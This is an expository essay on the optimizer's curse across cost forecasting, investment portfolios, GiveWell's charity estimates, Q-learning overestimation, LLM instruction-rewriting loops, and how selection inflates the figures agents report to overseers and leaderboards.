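An agency that favours projects with low cost estimates will also tend to select those whose costs are underestimated. In *What causes post-decision disappointment*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) fitted models to data on 5,610 transport infrastructure projects with a total cost overrun of $2.77 billion. They attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias, such as over-optimism or deliberate misrepresentation, and the rest to selection. Earlier research reviewed by Tran, by contrast, blamed cost overruns mainly on deliberate misrepresentation. If Vilkkumaa and Liesiö are right, making forecasters more honest would remove only a minority of the overrun, and agencies would also have to budget more than the winning estimate.

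### Funding more projects than are good

Some organisations fund every proposal they estimate to be above a bar, rather than a fixed number, so their estimates determine the size of the budget. Tran finds that when fewer than half of the proposals are truly good enough, naive decision-makers fund too many and Bayesian ones fund too few. When more than half are good enough, it's the other way round.

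The earlier example with an average value of 0 and a bar of 1 shows the first case. About 16% of options are truly above the bar, but the naive agent accepts 24% of them and the agent with the right bar accepts only 8%. The right bar still gives the best average result, but the agent using it rejects many excellent options. The naive agent accepts about 84% of the truly best 5% of options, while the agent with the right bar accepts about half.

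Vilkkumaa sees this as a dilemma for research funders, because projects that turn out to be exceptional are often the hardest to evaluate beforehand. Hardly anyone believed in Mario Capecchi's project on gene targeting in mammalian cells in the early 1980s, but it won a Nobel Prize in 2007. Vilkkumaa proposes starting many projects and later abandoning a large share of them, continuing only those that look most promising. This finds more exceptional projects, but it can be less cost-efficient in the short term than fully funding whatever looks best at the start.

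A funder can also spend part of its budget on better estimates. Vilkkumaa describes a decision-maker who plans to fund four of ten projects, A to D. Re-evaluating project E might show that it is better than D, in which case the decision-maker could expect to gain €400,000 by swapping them. The most useful projects to re-evaluate are usually those near the cutoff whose estimates are very uncertain.

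These evaluations cost money, and so does preparing the proposals. Salo, Liesiö and de Reyck, in *Optimizer's Curse in Project Portfolio Selection*, give an example in which a funder supports 20 of 100 proposals at €100,000 each. If each proposal costs €5,000 to prepare and €500 to evaluate once, the total cost is €2.55 million, more than a fifth of which is spent on preparing and evaluating proposals. The funder can save money by discarding half of the proposals after a single evaluation and paying for further evaluations only of the rest.

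### Investment portfolios

Investors can divide their money as finely as they like, so a small error in an estimate can move a lot of it. Harry Markowitz published the classical method for dividing it, mean-variance optimization, in 1952. The method uses estimates of each asset's average return, its variance and how it moves with other assets to calculate the best trade-off between return and risk.

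Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the main problem with mean-variance optimization is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. Without constraints, it can do worse than putting the same amount in every asset. *An updated review of (sub-)optimal diversification models* (2018) explains that the method puts too much money in assets with high estimated returns and low estimated variances, which may just be the assets whose estimates have large errors. The share given to each asset is especially sensitive to the estimated returns.

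The effect can be extreme when assets are similar. Take two funds that each return 5% a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.9. The best division is half in each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first fund's return at 6% and gets everything else right. The weights for the highest return per unit of risk are proportional to

- 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 for the first fund
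- 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4 for the second

So the investor should apparently put 136% of the money in the first fund and pay for the extra 36% by selling the second short. The investor expects a return of 6.4% above cash but earns 5% on average, the same as from an equal split, with a standard deviation of 21% instead of 19.5%. A one-point error is easy to make, because it would take about 80 years of data to reduce the noise in the estimated difference between these funds to one percentage point.

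An equal split avoids such errors because it doesn't use the estimated returns at all. Full shrinkage also leads to an equal split when assets are equally risky and equally correlated, because it gives them all the same corrected return. But an equal split may not be the best choice when some of the differences between assets are real and the investor can estimate them reasonably well. Michaud still considered mean-variance optimization better than many ad hoc methods at using information and accounting for a client's constraints.

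In *Portfolio Optimization in Practice*, Jorion (1992) used simulations to see how much measurement error affects such portfolios. One example was a portfolio of US and foreign bonds that was optimal for 1978–88, chosen with hindsight that an investor in 1978 would not have had. After allowing for sampling error, Jorion found no evidence that even this portfolio had beaten a world bond index.

### The dispute over GiveWell's estimates

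The charity evaluator GiveWell distributes hundreds of millions of dollars a year, guided by estimates of how much good each program does per dollar. It compares each program with giving cash to poor households, so a program rated 10x is estimated to do ten times as much good per dollar. A former GiveWell analyst discussed the optimizer's curse in Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019), but GiveWell's fullest response came after an essay by Noah Haber in 2022.

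Haber argued that funding whatever passes a bar favours uncertain programs, even if the funder is neutral about risk. Suppose the bar is 10x and a program is really worth 8x. It has a 2% chance of passing if the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1x, and a 31% chance if the standard deviation is 4x. So among programs whose true value is just below the bar, the uncertain ones get most of the money.

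In Haber's remedy, the evaluator gives each uncertain input a range of possible values and runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The evaluator then judges each program by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, instead of by its best-guess estimate.

GiveWell awarded the essay $20,000 as a joint winner of its contest for criticism. GiveWell accepted that it might be giving too much to uncertain programs, and that it adjusted for uncertainty case by case, with no general rule. It expected the contest entries to shift money between programs but probably not to change which charities it recommended.

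One commenter objected that Haber's illustration assumed normally distributed true values, which puts many programs close together. With a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.5, a program at the 95th percentile is worth 3.5 and one at the 99th is worth 4.5, so noise can easily reverse their order. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, which the commenter thought more realistic, the values were 7.5 and 17.5. Haber replied that the normal distribution was only for ease of explanation and that the proposed simulations didn't require it. The commenter later refined the argument, saying that the curse isn't a serious problem if the evaluator only cares about ranking programs correctly and the true values have heavier tails than the errors.

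Both conditions seem doubtful for GiveWell. A funder with a bar needs to know more than how programs rank, and GiveWell's estimates are products of several inputs, so their errors probably multiply too. A program that looks ten times as good can then have an error ten times as large. Suppose the median program is worth 1x and the logarithms of true values have a spread of 1. Two programs have unbiased estimates of 10x. If the logarithm of the first estimate has a noise of 0.5, its corrected value is 7.7x. If the second has a noise of 1, its corrected value is 5.2x, and it would need an estimate of about 22x to match the first. Unequal noise can therefore matter a lot even when true values are heavy-tailed.

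GiveWell published its full reply, *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, in December 2023. GiveWell mainly argues that it already discounts its inputs when the evidence is weak. The steepest example is deworming, where it counts 13% of the measured effect. It counts 74% for vitamin A supplements, whose trials it trusts more, and takes the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value.

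If these discounted inputs represent what GiveWell believes, judging programs by the 20th percentile would penalize uncertainty a second time. Suppose that after all discounts one program is worth 12x on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and another is worth 9x, with a standard deviation of 1. Their 20th percentiles are 7.8x and 8.2x, so the rule favours the second program even though it does less good on average.

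A percentile is also a poor substitute for Bayesian correction when nobody has discounted the inputs. In the project population, the rule subtracts 3.4 from any estimate with a noise of 4. An estimate of 20 becomes 16.6 when it should become 13.6, and an estimate of 12 becomes 8.6 when it should become 10.7. The rule subtracts too little from very high estimates and too much from ordinary ones, so GiveWell seems right to reject it.

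GiveWell says it could instead remove the discounts from its inputs and shrink each program's final estimate towards a prior for that program. It prefers to adjust inputs because it has a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise someone's income than of how cost-effective a deworming program should be. It admits it can't prove its approach is more accurate, since it never observes the true values.

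GiveWell also found cases where it had failed to follow this approach. Insecticide-treated bed nets work less well where mosquitoes have become resistant. GiveWell estimated resistance by averaging each country's test results, although in many countries these ranged from 0% to 100%. It reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell thinks this difference is mostly noise and may have directed money away from Chad. Under the square-root model, this gap would give Nigeria 4.4 times as much money as Chad. If nets worked equally well in both countries, the total benefit would then be about 6% lower than with an equal split.

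In another case, GiveWell assumed that the rotavirus vaccine could address 36% of children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Nigerian state of Bauchi but only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar. Yet a trial in India had found that the vaccine reduced severe rotavirus illness by 54%. Fixing this would barely change the final estimates, because rotavirus is only one of the diseases covered by the vaccination programs GiveWell supports. But GiveWell concludes that dividing data by age, region and disease makes it easier to select on noise.

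titotal also objects that GiveWell still seems to assess each program in isolation, without adjusting for the fact that it then selects among them. This wouldn't matter if every input were an accurate posterior belief, because learning that a program ranked first would then be no reason to discount it again. But the insecticide figures show that some inputs weren't accurate. titotal does approve of GiveWell's fund for top charities, which supports only programs backed by many randomized trials, and thinks this avoids most of the problem.

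Nobody has shown how much money a better correction would move. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, a blog post by a co-author of another contest entry, applies a rough correction using a normal prior. This drops New Incentives, which pays families in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, from second to fourth among GiveWell's top charities. It stays second if only an eighth of the uncertainty is included and falls to third if a quarter is. An evaluator that measured only some of its uncertainty could therefore rank charities in the wrong order.

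The post's author no longer endorses all of its arguments, and the calculation may count GiveWell's discounts twice. The change in rank also might not matter much. According to the post, GiveWell appears to fund charities in order, meeting each one's needs before moving to the next. If so, moving New Incentives from second to fourth changes its funding only if the money runs out before the fourth charity is fully funded.

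In 2023 GiveWell also promised to publish more about its uncertainty, including the 25th and 75th percentiles of its final estimates for top charities. An illustrative model of bed nets in Uganda had a best guess of 18x and a range from 7x to 27x. The GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen later said, in reply to a question online, that GiveWell hadn't added the full ranges yet and should. It had instead published checks that varied one input at a time, which can't show the total uncertainty. Cohen said GiveWell would add the ranges to its reports on top charities and include them in new reports, but it still didn't plan to base funding decisions on them or to model the uncertainty in every input. Its main defence against the curse is still to discount doubtful inputs.

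## What happens when an inflated value feeds later decisions?

So far, an overestimate has affected one decision at a time. But agents often calculate one value from another, as in Gelman's decision tree, where the value of entering the tree depended on the best action available inside it. When an agent learns values this way, an overestimate at a later step of a task can inflate the values at earlier steps and lead the agent to choose a worse action there.

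### How Q-learning works

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, in 1989. A program using it keeps, for each action a in each situation, or *state*, s, an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can.

Suppose the program takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It calculates a target from the reward and the highest estimate among the actions available in s′:

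target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a))

For example, if the reward is 2, γ is 0.9 and the highest estimate in the next state is 10, the target is 11. With an old estimate of 5 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 5.6.

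The optimizer's curse arises here because the program uses the highest estimate in s′ to update the value of the action that led there, so the inflation in that estimate carries over into the action's value. When the program later updates the actions that lead to s, it passes the inflation back another step. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually call this *maximization bias*, though *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also uses the name optimizer's curse.

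### A bad branch that looks good

In a standard example, a program starts in state A and can go right or left. If it goes right, the game ends with a reward of 0. If it goes left, it gets no immediate reward and reaches state B, where it can choose from many actions. Each action ends the game with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going right is therefore better by 0.1 on average.

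With eight actions at B, and estimates that are simple averages of the rewards so far, the program sees the following:

| Tries of each action at B | Average of the highest estimate at B | Chance that the highest estimate is above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 75% |
| 400 | −0.03 | 17% |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | under 1% |

The highest estimate averages zero only after about 200 tries of each action, or 1,600 in all. The estimated value of going left takes even longer to fall that far, because the program moves it only gradually towards the current maximum, so it still reflects the early maxima. If the program gives all past maxima equal weight, it needs nearly four times as many tries.

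Overestimating B's value causes mistakes one step earlier, when the program compares B with an option whose value it knows. At B itself, the program can't make a mistake because all eight actions are equally good.

Waltz and Okhrin ran this example in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) with a program that moved at random 10% of the time, so even a perfect learner would have gone left in 5% of games. After 500 games, Q-learning was still going left nearly twice as often.

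Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved a lower bound on the inflation in a similar problem. If the program has tried each of k actions N times and their rewards have standard deviation σ, the value of entering that branch is too high on average by at least

γ × σ × √(ln k) / √(π × ln 2 × N)

For eight actions tried once each, with σ = 1 and almost no discounting, the bound is 0.98, while the actual inflation is 1.42. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the program needs four times as much experience to halve it.

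Overestimates can also outlast underestimates. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate limits on how slowly the two kinds of error fade. The limit for overestimates can allow slower fading because the maximum selects positive errors and passes them on. These limits describe worst cases, so the difference may not appear in every run, but Lee found it in the average of ten runs of the two-branch example.

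### How inflation builds up over many steps

In a longer task, each state's estimated value can add new inflation to the inflation carried back from later states. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, and each action's estimate has an error spread evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose also that these errors never average out, perhaps because the program can't represent the values exactly. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz showed in 1993 that the highest of m such estimates is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.82 for ten actions.

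Let b be the average inflation of an action's value once learning has settled down. With γ = 0.99, it has to satisfy

b = 0.99 × (b + 0.82)

so b is 81, although no single error is larger than 1. If the inflation is 81 everywhere, the program behaves exactly as it would without it. But suppose the errors in one self-contained part of the task are only half as large. The inflation there is about 40, so the program will prefer the noisier part unless the other is really better by more than about 40.

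### Overestimation in Atari games

In 2015, a Google DeepMind program called DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from screen images, using Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) investigated whether DQN overestimated the values of its actions and whether this made it play worse.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" showed that overestimation doesn't require random rewards. If the actions in a state are equally good and the errors in their estimates add up to zero without all being zero, at least one estimate must be too high. With ten such actions and a root-mean-square error of 1, the highest estimate is at least 0.33 too high, whatever caused the errors. This matters for the paper's Atari experiments because the games were deterministic.

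DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues pointed out that this need not be harmful if the overestimate is uniform, and DQN did play Pong perfectly while slightly overestimating how well it would do. But in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates grew enormously.

To reduce the problem, they adapted an earlier method called Double Q-learning. The program keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best next action and the other to value it. This resembles a held-out evaluation, but it can produce values that are too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate has a noise of 1. With one set, the higher estimate averages 1.20. With two sets, the program picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the value it uses averages 0.76, below the best action's value of 1.

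DQN already kept an older copy of its network, so van Hasselt and colleagues built Double DQN, which used that copy to value the actions the current network picked. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, this raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. Learning in Asterix and Wizard of Wor also became much more stable. Since they had changed only how the program calculated its targets, these results are good evidence that overestimation had been harming DQN's play.

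In the detailed results, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one. In Centipede, DQN scored 63% and Double DQN scored 21%.

### When overestimation helps

Overestimating an uncertain branch can help a program if the branch is actually good. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) used the two-branch example with eight actions at B. The average reward for these actions was either −0.1 or +0.1, with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1 added to each reward. When the average was −0.1, every method tested learned to go right, and Double Q-learning did so fastest. When it was +0.1, ordinary Q-learning learned to go left fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse strategy.

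Lan and colleagues attribute this to exploration. A program that overestimates B goes there often and collects the rewards that correct its estimate, while one that underestimates B rarely goes there, so its estimate may stay too low. The same asymmetry exists between wrongly adopting a new option and wrongly keeping a default.

Overestimation is still a haphazard way to explore. Researchers often give programs a bonus for trying actions whose values are uncertain, and the bonus shrinks as the uncertainty falls. As van Hasselt and colleagues note, Q-learning's overestimates arise only after a value has been updated, so they can attach to actions whose values seem certain.

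### Newer methods

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly treated overestimation as something to adjust, because minimizing it doesn't reliably produce the best play.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Its second network is only an older copy of the first, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. When the researchers trained two sets of estimates that learn from each other, overestimation fell in 42 games and play improved in 47. Overall performance rose 31% on a measure that ignores the most extreme scores.

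They then separated the two sets of estimates further by giving each its own network. This removed much more overestimation, and in many games the estimates became too low. But the improvement over Double DQN was only 23%. When they also gave each network its own store of past experience, overestimation fell again and play became much worse. Less overestimation therefore didn't mean better decisions. But these changes also affected how well the networks learned, so the reduction in overestimation may not itself have been harmful.

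Other methods vary the correction by place, time or number of actions. Döring and colleagues' method tracks how widely returns vary, then relies on Double Q-learning where they vary a lot and on ordinary Q-learning elsewhere. They point out that either method alone can fail when ordinary Q-learning overestimates one branch of a problem and Double Q-learning underestimates another. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that both biases grow with the number of actions. Their method uses one set of estimates to choose a shortlist of actions, then takes the highest value the other set gives to any action on it, so a longer shortlist moves the bias upwards.

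Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, phased in the correction for overestimation. Their program starts with targets close to the maximum estimated action value and gradually switches to the average value of the actions it takes. On simulated movement tasks, adding this to two standard methods raised their average scores from 493 to 740 and from 658 to 746. This doesn't show that the early overestimation was useful, because using the maximum also lets the value of good later actions raise the estimates for earlier ones faster. Using the maximum also sped up learning in a small experiment without any added noise.

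### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

The self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied also carry an inflated value forward, but in a different way. When a loop accepts a rewritten instruction, that instruction becomes the *incumbent*, which later rewrites have to beat. If luck raised the incumbent's score, the loop compares every later rewrite with that inflated score.

Hu and Tang's main experiment used Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify questions by the kind of answer they seek (TREC), classify messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question.", and lasted 20 rounds. In each round, the model was given four of its mistakes and then wrote its four rewrites. The loop used the same selection questions every time.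 They wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each condition eight times.

All figures in this table are in percentage points:

| Task and model size | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
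| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The loops' estimates, covered in the last two columns, became much more accurate on every task when more questions were used, although the result for Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. The loops' choices, reflected in the held-out gains, clearly improved only on TREC. On the other two tasks, few of the models' rewrites helped much, so measuring them better could do little to improve the choices.

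With 16 questions on Banking77, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the loops were making steady progress.

The loop can't fully remove this error by shrinking each accepted gain. Across 151 runs with 16 questions, shrinkage reduced the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks. A lucky set of questions can raise every candidate's score together, and comparing the candidates doesn't reveal this. Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average error and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

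### Why most later rewrites were harmful

In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out questions, 75% to 100% of the first-round rewrites for TREC were better than the original sentence. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the incumbent, depending on the task and model. On average, these later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

This is probably because a one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, while a more developed one has parts that already work and that a rewrite can break. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, also had difficulty improving a good instruction of its own. Only 5% of its rewrites for TREC were improvements, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points. The pattern was much the same when a larger model wrote the instructions for the smallest one.

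Inflated scores can make a loop that keeps whatever scores better get worse while it appears to improve. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the loop measures each difference with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 8 points, a plausible figure for 16 questions. At least one of four rewrites looks like an improvement 71% of the time. If the loop used fresh questions in each round, it would lose 3.5 points per round on average, and each accepted change would look like a gain. With 256 questions, the standard deviation would be 2 points and the loop would lose only about 0.1 points per round.

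The main experiment didn't show such a decline, even with 16 questions. One possible reason is that the loops reused their questions.

### A lucky incumbent

Suppose the incumbent is really 60% accurate but got 12 of the 16 selection questions right (75%). A new instruction has to get at least 13 right to replace it. If the new instruction is 65% accurate and its score is independent of the incumbent's, it has a 13% chance of replacing the incumbent. If the incumbent had got only 10 right, close to its true accuracy, the better instruction would have had a 49% chance.

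Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. The incumbent's inflated score is harder to beat, so it also makes the loop less likely to accept bad changes. An instruction that is only 50% accurate would have an 11% chance of beating a score of 10, but a 1% chance of beating a score of 12. When most rewrites are harmful, a lucky incumbent may therefore do more good than harm.

There is some evidence for lock-in. With 16 questions, changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points expected from the statistical model for fresh questions. A smaller overstatement is expected if part of a new instruction's luck only cancels the old one's. But later candidates are rewrites of the incumbent and answer the same questions, so they may also share some of its luck, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

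It is also unclear whether lock-in made the loops miss real improvements. In one group of runs, 14% of late candidates scored slightly better than the incumbent on the held-out questions, and the loops accepted almost none of them. But these differences were all within one standard error of zero, so they may not have been real.

In one setting, with three runs, Hu and Tang drew new questions in every round. The loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and 39% were harmful instead of 25%. The final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This suggests removing lock-in can make a loop worse, but the experiment was small, and the loops with new questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

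### Two published optimizers

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA and MIPROv2, two published programs that use language models to improve instructions. Both programs choose which instruction to return based on its score on a set of validation questions. The table shows how much this score and held-out accuracy rose, in percentage points. The GEPA figures are from runs limited to 1,000 evaluations, each of one instruction on one question.

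| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

When GEPA scored instructions on 16 questions, the gains it reported were far too high, but the instructions it returned were about as good as those it found with 256. GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test questions, so this doesn't mean that they were inflated. Scoring each instruction on fewer questions leaves more evaluations for search. In longer runs of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA collected 91 instructions with 16 questions and only 9 with 256, yet the held-out gains on TREC were similar,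 at 18.5 and 19.0 points respectively. The extra search apparently made up for the less accurate scoring.

MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions in advance, so it chose from almost the same candidates with the smaller and larger validation sets. The larger set doubled the held-out gain on TREC and did better in all five pairs of runs. This is the study's clearest case of noise leading to a worse choice, because the measurement improved while the options barely changed.

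### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If small test sets let harmful changes through, a stricter rule might help. Hu and Tang compared keep-if-better with three stricter rules. One required a statistically significant improvement. Another chose a candidate using half of the questions and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third used a Bayesian threshold like the one for acting or abstaining, with the average and spread of true effects taken from pilot runs.

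On isolated decisions with 16 fresh questions, the keep-if-better rule lowered accuracy by about half a point on average. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better per decision than keep-if-better, mostly because it accepted a change 8% of the time instead of 44%.

Over whole runs, none of the other rules did better overall than keep-if-better. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better on average and the rule with two halves ended 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test did much worse on TREC, where it accepted only three changes in 16 runs, compared with 41 for keep-if-better. Its final gains there were 7 points lower for the smaller model and 12 points lower for the larger one.

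Lock-in may explain why the advantage disappeared. The isolated decisions used fresh questions, so the incumbent did not benefit from a lucky score. In a whole run, a lucky incumbent is already hard to replace, and a stricter rule makes replacing it even harder. Rejecting a good rewrite also does more harm in a run, because all the later rounds then start from a worse instruction. On TREC, where the first rewrites were usually large improvements, this could easily outweigh the benefit of avoiding some harmful changes later.

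The Bayesian rule also depended on pilot runs for its prior. It did worst on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run and the rule ended 5.7 points below keep-if-better. A better prior might have helped. The experiment could reliably detect only an average improvement of about 3 points or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

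## What goes wrong when the inflated number is reported to human overseers?

An agent that picks the best of several similar plans can overestimate that plan's value and still choose correctly. The overestimate becomes a problem once the agent reports it to an overseer, a person who uses the report to decide whether the plan goes ahead. The overseer usually compares the reported value with something that didn't go through the same selection.

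Suppose a company asks an agent for a way to cut costs. None of the plans it considers would really save anything, and its estimates of the savings have independent, normally distributed errors with a noise of $1 million. The agent reports the plan with the highest estimate. The overseer could compare this estimate with:

- **a bar:** carrying out any plan costs $1 million.
- **a rival proposal:** a manager has suggested a single plan that would really save $0.5 million, and its estimate has the same noise.
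- **a risk limit:** the overseer wants a 95% chance that the plan saves something, which at face value means an estimate above $1.64 million.

| Plans considered | Average reported saving | True saving | Chance of passing the bar | Chance of beating the rival | Chance of meeting the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | 16% | 36% | 5% |
| 3 | $0.85 million | $0 | 40% | 61% | 14% |
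| 10 | $1.54 million | $0 | 82% | 81% | 40% |
| 30 | $2.04 million | $0 | 99% | 92% | 79% |

The harm comes when the overseer spends $1 million on one of the agent's plans or turns down the manager's better plan. The agent's choice among its own plans does no harm, because they are all equally useless. Considering more plans makes the agent's report more impressive but the recommended plan no better. If the manager had also reported the best of thirty plans, each really worth $0.5 million, the manager's proposal would win about three times in four.

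### What the overseer needs to know

Smith and Winkler begin their 2006 paper with an executive in this position. Her analysts recommend an innovative investment that they expect to be very profitable. The analysis seems fair and unbiased to her, but she is still sceptical. Smith and Winkler think the optimizer's curse justifies her doubts. She can work out how sceptical to be by using Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism".

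She needs to know the noise and the prior for that. In the earlier population (average 10, spread 3, noise 4), she should expect 13.6 from a project reported at 20, but if the noise were only 1, she should expect 19.

She may also need to know how many projects the agent considered, depending on how much she knows about the population of projects. If she knows the population's average and spread, the number of projects considered makes no difference, as in Dawid's selection paradox. But if this kind of project is new to her, she has to judge the average partly from the report. An estimate of 20 suggests a high average if the agent looked at only one project, but not if it picked the best of thirty.

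If the overseer knows the spread and the noise but has no idea of the average, the right correction is to subtract the average inflation for the number of projects considered. An estimate of 20 becomes 17.3 if the agent picked the best of three projects, 15.1 for the best of ten and 13.5 for the best of thirty. The agent should report how many options it estimated, including any it dropped early. Thirty versions of one plan call for a smaller correction than thirty separate plans, because their estimates share most of their errors.

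### Discounting too much

The overseer also needs to know whether the agent has already corrected its figure. Suppose the agent reports the corrected value of 13.6, and the overseer takes this for a raw estimate and shrinks it again, to 11.3. If the alternative is a bond that pays 12.5, the overseer will buy the bond and earn 1.1 less on average. If each assumes the other makes the correction, neither does, and the overseer will expect 20.

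The agent can prevent both mistakes by reporting the raw value, the corrected value, the noise and the prior. An overseer who disagrees with the prior can then apply a different one to the raw value.

An overseer who doesn't know the noise or the prior might take 10% off the next forecast because past projects earned 10% less than forecast on average. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2022) shows how a similar rule, subtracting the average past disappointment from each new estimate, can make a decision-maker too pessimistic.

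In their example, a project costs 0.4, and its revenue is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Half of the estimates are exactly right, and the other half are random numbers from the same range. An entrepreneur who takes estimates at face value accepts projects with estimates above 0.4. Their average estimate is 0.7 but their average revenue is 0.6, so she starts subtracting 0.1 from each estimate, which means she accepts only projects originally estimated above 0.5. Those estimates are too high by 0.125 on average, so she raises the threshold again. It eventually settles at about 0.53.

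The best bar is 0.3, because the average project earns more than it costs. With that bar, she would gain an average of 0.123 per proposal, including those she turns down. She would gain 0.120 if she ignored the past disappointments, but she gains only 0.109 by correcting for them.

Like the percentile rule that Haber proposed to GiveWell, this fixed discount corrects the highest estimates too little. With her final discount of 0.13, she expects a project estimated at 1 to earn 0.87, but it will earn 0.75 on average.

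### Adding up many small decisions

An overseer may have to judge the total value of an agent's work rather than a single plan. The agent can overstate that total even if it chooses correctly each time, as in the decision tree that Gelman describes in *The optimizer's curse*.

Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 supply contracts. Each contract has two possible suppliers, and the better one would actually save the company $100 compared with the other. The company currently uses the better supplier for half of the contracts. The agent estimates each supplier's value with noise of $100 and picks the one with the higher estimate, which is the best it can do with this information.

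The agent picks the better supplier 76% of the time, so the company gains $26 per contract on average, or $26,000 over 1,000 contracts. But if the agent adds up the estimated gains, it will report about $70,000. If the review costs $50,000, an overseer who relies on the report will pay for the review, and the company will lose $24,000.

Random errors largely cancel in a sum, but the inflation doesn't, because it averages $44 per contract. With 1,000 contracts, the agent's total will be close to $70,000 nearly every time. An overseer who repeated the analysis with fresh estimates and added up the winners would get almost the same wrong total. To get the right total, the overseer could correct each estimate before adding them up, or check what a random sample of the contracts really saved.

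Rogard, Lu and Gelman considered two ways of correcting the total. One was a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses the estimates to fit a distribution of true values. The other was the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model to estimate how large the overestimate usually is.

### Reported scores of AI systems

People who choose an AI system often rely on a leaderboard, which ranks systems by their scores on a fixed set of tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much selection inflates the top scores. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from a leaderboard's results, ranked the systems again and checked how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks.

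The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard ranked 173 systems on 500 software problems, with two tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that selection had inflated this score by 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 leaderboards, estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

As a check, they ranked systems on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The top system's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 points after it. This method isolates the luck that comes from which tasks are on the leaderboard. It can't detect other causes of high scores, such as a developer training a system on the test questions, so the total overstatement could be larger.

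Even an inflation of 0.9 points may not matter to a buyer who just wants the best system on the list. It matters more if the buyer compares the leader's score with a required accuracy or with the score of a system tested only once.

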